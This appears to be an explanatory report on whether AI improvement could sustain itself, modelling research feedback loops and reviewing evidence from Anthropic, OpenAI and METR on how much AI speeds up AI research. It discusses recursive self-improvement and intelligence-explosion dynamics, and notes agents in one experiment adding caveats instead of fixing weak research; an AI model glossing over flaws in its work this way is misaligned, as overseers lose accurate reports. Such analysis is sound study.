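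People who want the best results may still spend more in total. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and the rise reflects how much its researchers use agents more than what each task costs.

If, as estimated above, algorithmic efficiency triples and a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing each year, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls roughly 4.5-fold a year, to about 1 per cent of its original level after three years. The lowest and highest estimates of efficiency gains imply yearly falls of threefold and fifteenfold. But the computation used to train a leading model has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so the cost of training one has roughly tripled annually.

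Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved only about twentyfold in roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. The larger gains went to companies that could afford enormous models. Other people benefit mainly by using those models, often paying much less than the models are worth to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. Their answers imply that chatbots' benefit to users is substantially larger than the providers' revenue.

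## Under what conditions would AI improvement sustain itself?

AI improvement would sustain itself if each gain in AI ability sped up research enough to produce a further gain at least as large, even after companies stopped adding people and chips. The most careful published estimate suggests that each gain now leads to a further gain a little over half its size, though some reasonable assumptions make that figure much smaller. Feedback of the estimated strength can still double the pace of progress while companies keep adding people and chips, so a visible speed-up doesn't prove that AI could keep improving by itself.

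AI improvement would sustain itself only if the gains from AI research grew faster than the difficulty of the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could slow down even if AI did every research job as well as people do, at the same cost, because each discovery might be much harder to make than the one before. Their argument contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

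### Jones's equation for new ideas

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe where new ideas come from. For AI, it can be written as:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster discoveries come when research effort grows. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries can speed up research by giving researchers better methods, or slow it down because researchers have already used up the easy ideas.

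Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises when φ is below 1, stays constant when φ equals 1, and rises when φ is above 1. The table shows a level of technology that starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year, with constant research effort.

| Year | Fading (φ = 0.5) | Steady (φ = 1) | Accelerating (φ = 1.5) |
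|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

In the accelerating case, the equation reaches infinity in year 20. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

In industries from farming to chips, φ has been well below 1, so progress fades unless research effort keeps growing. Growth stays steady only if the extra effort exactly makes up for the rising difficulty, which happens when:

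growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ / (1 − φ)

This ratio is the return to research. A return of 1 means that research effort has to grow as fast as the technology does.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion. They concluded that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. This makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely, but it could still happen if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

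### Adding AI to the research team

Cunningham and colleagues add two links to Jones's equation. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress in AI then accelerates without outside help if:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

The product on the left is the strength of the loop. Suppose researchers find a trick that makes training 10 per cent more efficient. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, this raises the index by about 0.6 points. If each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, effort rises by a little over 5 per cent. With a return to research of 1, efficiency eventually rises by about the same amount. The next round adds about 3 per cent, and the one after that less than 2. The gains keep shrinking, and the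 total, including the original 10 per cent, is about 24 per cent. If the loop's strength were above 1, each round would be bigger than the last.

The same formula implies that a weaker loop still speeds up progress while outside inputs are growing. If the loop's strength is s, algorithms eventually improve 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as they would without it, so a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. But if companies stopped adding people and chips, progress would slow down again.

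### How close is the loop to 1?

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the assumption about effort on the growth of staff at leading AI companies, which has been two- to threefold a year, and of the stock of AI chips, which has been about 3.3-fold.

With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5 points, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

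Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that is right, and the whole speed-up came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it only loosely matches the 16-point gain.

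More recent claims are larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's best unreleased model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. By the same formula, a twelvefold speed-up reaches the threshold only if it came from a gain of no more than about 16 ECI points. Opus 4.8 had already gained that many, and the newer, unreleased model is presumably better, so even a twelvefold speed-up probably falls short of the threshold.

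### Which number decides the result?

Cunningham and colleagues apply their formula only to the fourfold speed-up and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. The table extends it to other values. The two smaller speed-ups are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | Extra research effort per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it rises tenfold |
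|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The last column uses the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold gain in efficiency a year. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3). At that return, the loop would already be sustaining itself with a fourfold speed-up.

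However, a tenfold gain fits the measured rise in the ECI only with the lower slope of about 3.5 points, which comes from comparing Meta's Llama models. With that slope, the strength of the loop is 2.1 × 3.5 × 0.087, or 0.64.

The two most disputed numbers, the return to research and the slope, therefore largely cancel out. Their product is the number of ECI points that algorithms add each year divided by the growth rate of research effort, and algorithms add about 7 or 8 points a year on either set of assumptions. The growth of research effort and the amount of effort that each ECI point adds matter more.

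If research effort had only doubled each year, the fourfold case would give a return to research of 0.89 instead of 0.56. Effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute spent running coding AI grew 100-fold in six months. Counting that as extra effort would lower the estimated return.

The extra effort per point is even less certain, because research requires computers to run experiments as well as researchers' own work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training leading models. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6 (the cube root of four), and the loop's strength falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

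Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating this number from what companies spend on running AI for research. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on AI work shows how much research effort depends on that work. One more ECI point seems to help about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the model, though this estimate comes from data published in 2023. No company has published this share, so the table shows what different shares would imply, keeping the return to research at 1 and the slope at 6.5.

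| Share of research spending used to run AI | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.73 to 1.46 |

By this method, AI improvement could sustain itself only if running AI took up more than half of research spending. That share is probably no longer tiny, given how heavily OpenAI's researchers now use agents. But experiments also need a lot of computing, and would still need it even if AI did all the thinking.

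### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be only 1.8 times as strong.

The difference most likely comes from how much research effort each gain in capability adds. Two small changes to that number reproduce Naam's range. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, fourfold and twofold speed-ups give strengths of 0.19 and 0.09. If running AI takes 10 per cent of research spending, the strength is between 0.10 and 0.20. Naam also emphasises diminishing returns, so a lower return to research may explain part of the gap.

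His evidence comes from OpenAI's own use of AI. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, a project of 20 such tasks would succeed without help about 5 per cent of the time. These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI can replace a researcher, but they don't measure how much faster a researcher works with AI.

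I. J. Good's argument and Naam's reply are both about AI that works alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count any help from AI. For the period their data cover, a strength nearer to Naam's range seems more realistic than 0.56, because a fourfold speed-up in engineers' work is not a fourfold increase in research. The strength is probably rising, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

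### Why chips never sustained their own improvement

The same return to research was about 5 for computer chips, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by just under 7 per cent, reaching 18 times its 1971 level by 2014. The return is about 7 using their narrower count of researchers and about 4.6 using their broader one.

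Chip research thus had much higher returns than AI research seems to have. If doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1), then with effort held fixed, the growth rate of chip density would have halved after about five doublings. With a return of 1, progress in AI algorithms would slow that much after one doubling.

Chips still could not sustain their own improvement, because they could not do the research. The improvement would have sustained itself only if a 1 per cent gain in chips had added 0.2 per cent to research effort at no extra cost, on top of the design help engineers already got from computers.

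Research has a lower return in AI than in hardware, but AI can do some of the AI research itself. If AI became as useful to chip designers as it reportedly is to Anthropic's engineers, hardware research could have both the higher return and a contribution from AI.

### Wider loops through chips and money

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes feedback loops in which AI improves its own software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought, the research group that published it, studies the effects of advanced AI. It argues that the two wider loops could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. It thinks that once AI has fully automated the work involved, each of the first two loops would more likely than not accelerate progress, and the third very likely would eventually.

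A rough calculation supports the idea that chip design could be a strong loop. Suppose each ECI point sped up chip research by 8.7 per cent, the figure for AI research in the fourfold case. With a return of 5 and the same 6.5-point slope, the loop's strength would be 2.8. Even a 3 per cent gain in chip research per point would be almost enough for the loop to sustain itself. But the return of 5 comes from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and it is probably lower now. The chip loop is also slower, because a new chip takes years to design and needs a factory that can make it, while a company can put a better algorithm into its next model within months.

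Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), whose model Cunningham and colleagues build on, worked out what happens when several feedback loops are linked. They list everything that builds up over time, such as better algorithms, chips and data, and tabulate how strongly each one speeds up the growth of the others. Improvement sustains itself if the largest eigenvalue of this table exceeds 1. The eigenvalue measures how much a gain grows as it passes around the whole network, so several loops can sustain improvement together even when none could do so alone.

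Revenue is one of these links, because better AI brings in money that pays for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each ECI point raised revenue by about 7.6 per cent. If companies then increased their spending on training compute in proportion to revenue, this loop alone would have a strength of about 0.5. Adding the 0.56 for algorithms brings the total to just above 1.

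That result is close to a best case, because revenue also grows as more people find out about existing models, and AI companies have paid for much of their computing with investors' money. The loop is far weaker when it depends on growth in the whole economy. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8 per cent over three years. At 14 or 15 ECI points a year, a loop that depended on that growth would have a strength of about 0.001. The money loop is therefore strong only while AI companies take a rapidly growing share of the world's spending.

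### Bursts that end

An acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then stop, because the numbers in the condition change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can speed up. If each part takes 50 hours and AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Making that part a hundred times faster reduces the total only to 50.5 hours. Progress could look explosive at first and then nearly stop, until AI learned to improve the other part too.

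Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. AI tends to help most with speeding up programs like this, because a computer can easily check whether a program runs faster, while checking whether a new model design will still work well at a hundred times the size is much harder.

METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements more cheaply than people could, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on a run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run, so they only hint at how agents behave in general.

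Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents solves many problems sooner but doesn't make it possible to solve much harder ones. He acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like. If he is right, companies can't make up for weak ideas by running millions of copies of the same model.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the end of a burst of AI improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the help that AI gives to later research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. Only help that ends up in the next model counts, so code that reviewers reject adds nothing. People can remain part of the process if they check and use the AI's work quickly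 enough.

Burtsev assumes for illustration that each kind of AI has a ceiling and that research gets harder as AI approaches it. In his standard example, the difficulty is 2 / (1 − x), where x is progress toward the ceiling on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI's help stays at 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when AI is a third of the way to the ceiling, and reaches 0.5 at two-thirds. Once the number dropped below 1, small gains would no longer multiply and the burst of progress would end, though AI would keep improving. A new design could raise the ceiling and start another burst.

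### Acceleration in some abilities only

AI might get better and better at AI research while its other abilities improve at an ordinary pace. The core loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues separate from the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy. If algorithmic gains improve the broad skills less and less, progress in those skills may not accelerate even when the loop sustains itself.

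Developers can train AI much more easily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as speeding up a program, than on running a hospital or judging a business plan. Naam therefore expects AI to become superhuman in formal mathematics and parts of programming without having equally good judgement elsewhere.

People disagree about whether AI research is the kind of work AI already does well. The Noahpinion post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks it resembles mathematics, where AI is unusually good, and offers many easy gains to a system that combines great persistence with wide knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues agree that such a system could improve its benchmark scores quickly, but think it might still miss the major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new surroundings. They also acknowledge that a narrow system might find such a breakthrough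 while trying to raise its score, and that its other abilities could then catch up.

### Why fast progress is not proof

A company can make rapid progress without a self-sustaining loop by doubling its budget. In Burtsev's basic model, the larger budget speeds up discovery but also brings the harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number doesn't change.

A self-sustaining loop can also start almost unnoticed. Suppose that, without feedback from AI, rising difficulty would shrink a small lead to 37 per cent of its size in a year, and that each improvement takes six months to reach the next model. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the lead would grow by 6 or 7 per cent a year, which is too little to distinguish from the normal unevenness of AI progress.

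The six-month delay also limits how fast a strong loop can run. If the reproduction number is 2, a lead can at most double every six months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if the time needed to go around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can stay faster than exponential for ever without reaching infinity.

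We could miss a self-sustaining loop by looking at only one company. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, staff who change jobs or shared tools. Neither laboratory could sustain its progress alone, but the two together could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

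All this makes the recent 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic hard to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If algorithms supplied about half of the earlier progress and compute's contribution has not changed, algorithms must now be improving almost three times as fast as before. If AI caused all of that increase, a loop with a strength of about 0.65, well short of 1, could explain it. But this calculation can't rule out a stronger loop, because it assumes the pace has settled at its new level.

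The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown faster than its models' abilities. This is compatible with METR's view that training compute was not the cause, if the extra money went into experiments or running AI for researchers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed could be read in several ways.

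thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and relays METR's finding that it saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in that finding. It also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Extrapolating the share of research that AI leads may show when AI could take over the work, but the pace after that would depend on how much each new model improved research and how much harder the research had become.

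## How much does AI now speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI has probably made research about twice as fast and raised the overall pace of progress by about 60 per cent. Staff there often report speed-ups of four times or more, and the gains on single tasks can be larger. For example, Anthropic's model Claude has made a small training program run 52 times faster. But AI has done much less to speed up choosing a question, waiting for experiments to run and deciding what the results mean.

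### What the companies count

Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 64 per cent was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

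These shares give a rough idea of the possible speed-up, though they don't measure speed. Suppose they show how staff time would be divided among the kinds of work without AI. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, staff would finish in 74 per cent of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If AI also halved the time for the 64 per cent at AL3, the speed-up would be 2.4 times. The index doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic bases its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

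Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

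Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one kind of error, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. No company would have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes made Anthropic's system more reliable but didn't save it four years of an engineer's time.

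In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

### The 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

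The test is good evidence that Claude has improved, because the task stayed the same. The 52-fold figure is much weaker evidence of how much Claude speeds up research. It depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains leading models, which leaves far less to remove.

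### How much AI can do without help

OpenAI's agents do much worse on the company's own research tasks. Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that, from January to July 2026, the agents could complete tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, with an 80 per cent success rate. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim can be true despite the earlier results, because the definition allows for human help.

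Anthropic's results look better than OpenAI's, but the two aren't comparable because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by how long a person would need. On Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Both companies rely on AI to decide whether a task succeeded.

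An unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes explaining it to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At that success rate, the researcher averages just under two hours per task, about one and a half times as fast as working alone. The advantage disappears if explaining and checking take more than about 83 minutes, which may often happen in research because it can be hard to see that an experiment was badly designed.

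### Trials that compare work with and without AI

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a likely range of 2 to 39 per cent. That result applies to tools that are now long out of date.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

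The second trial probably understated the benefit, because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

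This will be hard to fix because, as AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do will be the ones who benefit least from it.

### Why people overestimate the speed-up

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their estimates were much higher than the trial results.

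| Evidence | Period | Speed-up with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First METR trial | early 2025 | 0.84 times |
| Second METR trial, new developers | late 2025 | 1.04 times |
| Second METR trial, returning developers | late 2025 | 1.22 times |
| METR survey, value of work | early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR survey, speed of work | early 2026 | 3 times |
| Anthropic staff poll, amount of output | March 2026 | 4 times |

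The survey asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful a person's work has become. They differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks easier. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on important work that AI can't help with, and 10 hours using AI to build charts and tools that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher appears to work three times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have spent all 40 hours on the important work. If the charts and tools are worth as much as 30 hours of that work, the week is worth 60 hours of it instead of 40, or one and a half times as much.

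People also misjudge how long things take. Developers in the first METR trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down, an overestimate of 40 percentage points. The survey's respondents may have made the same mistake. The median respondent remembered AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down developers in the first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, but I still wouldn't put much weight on what the respondents remembered.

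METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects they were more careful because they knew about the earlier results. Seven people said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident both were exaggerating. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

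The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, published in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Staff estimated how much more they produced with AI than they would have without it, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects should reduce the problem of easy extra tasks, but the answers still depend on staff imagining how they would work without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought.

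METR (2026) used work transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that AI made the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. Because the staff chose which tasks to give to AI, METR treats the result as a rough upper limit and believes the overall gain was substantially lower.

### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can do more than help researchers. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work.

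Kirgis and colleagues chose this approach because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of AI use, extra money for GPUs and full web access. Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

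The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were similar to those of the human researchers.

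The agents failed because of poor judgement. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

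Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the problem was not unique to Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Anthropic had a much better result in April 2026, when it asked a team of agents how well a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how much of a performance gap a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always check whether an idea had worked. The agents in the NeurIPS projects had no such score. Even the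 Anthropic agents' method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It asked Claude what to do next and had another copy of Claude compare the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

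How much this weakness matters depends on what kind of work makes AI better. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies needs open-ended research. If very little of it does, their result is weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress than it seems.

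### AI takes the easy improvements first

Even on incremental work, the gains from AI may run out quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to a program with apples on a tree. A robot picks apples cheaply but can only reach the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is:

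share left = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that AI can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A are how fast people and AI find improvements for a given amount of money. Suppose AI can find half of the improvements, and finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same spending (λ = 0.5, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1).

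| Units of money spent | Found by AI alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 86% |

AI is far ahead at first, but people overtake it. The best plan in this example is to spend 2.2 units on AI and everything after that on people. By then the AI would have found 44 per cent of the improvements, and people would have needed 5.9 units to find as many. After that, people would still find about a tenth of what was left with each unit, as before. In this model, AI therefore has only a level effect on research.

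Cunningham and Shetty estimate that AI agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of a professional's work to a given program, and that running them again would not double this. A second agent would not help much, because it would look for the same improvements as the first.

Their examples fit the idea fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training 11 per cent faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but didn't think any of them was groundbreaking. In the contest to train NanoGPT quickly, two improvements found with AI's help each cut training time by about 1 per cent. Muon, a new training method that people invented during the contest, cut it by 21 per cent and has since been used to train models with up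 to a trillion parameters.

The model leaves out two things that would make AI more useful. A human discovery such as Muon can create new easy improvements for AI to find, and AI helps people make harder discoveries faster. New AI models also arrive every few months, and each can find slightly harder improvements than the last. If they keep arriving, the separate jumps could look like one lasting acceleration, much as a series of S-curves can look like an exponential.

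### Help with hardware

AI also gets more out of the chips that companies already own. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes many versions of a program and keeps the best, sped up an important routine in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide. Another system, TTT-Discover, improved a routine used in the protein-modelling program AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent over the best human version. The engineers who set that problem said the system took a similar approach to the best people but executed it better.

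A faster routine speeds up only part of a training run. If the routine that AlphaEvolve improved had taken up a twentieth of the training time, the improvement would have shortened the whole run by about 1 per cent. The scheduling gain is worth a lot of money to a company as large as Google, but it is small compared with the effect of buying more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or about 0.7 per cent every two days.

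Improvements like these take effect as soon as engineers install the new code, but a better chip layout requires a new chip, which takes years to reach data centres. Google has used AI to arrange the components on several generations of its own AI chips, although other researchers dispute whether its method beats commercial design software. Because of this delay, the AI models of 2026 have contributed almost nothing to the chips in use today, and any large effect they have on chip design has yet to appear.

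### From faster tasks to faster progress

A huge speed-up in one part of research can have a modest effect on the whole. If coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour project, making it 52 times faster still leaves a project of nearly 61 hours, including waiting for experiments. Researchers can work on something else while they wait, but then they need more chips to run the extra experiments. Anthropic already has a similar problem because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

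In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. Claude's inability to replace a researcher is therefore not a good reason to expect progress to stay at its old pace.

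METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. This is closer to Anthropic's finding than it sounds, because the range includes values below and above a doubling. METR guessed that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI raised it by a further 60 per cent. At the ends of METR's range, the increase due to AI would be 35 or 105 per cent.

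The research itself must have sped up by more than that, because about half of the earlier progress came from extra training compute, which would have been available anyway. If AI contributed entirely through better algorithms, it made the search for them between 2 and 2.4 times as fast. This is well below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in March and the twelvefold one that some reported later. The estimate is only as reliable as METR's guess of 80 per cent.

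## Which limits could slow or stop the growth?

The growth of AI computing power will probably slow within a few years, because the largest buyers cannot keep raising their spending at the present rate. Shortages of electricity and chips could slow it sooner. AI would still improve, since chips and methods keep getting better, but the hardest abilities could arrive years later than present trends suggest. A shortage of experiments or data is less certain. Governments, local residents and the companies themselves can also choose to slow the growth.

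### How long can spending keep rising?

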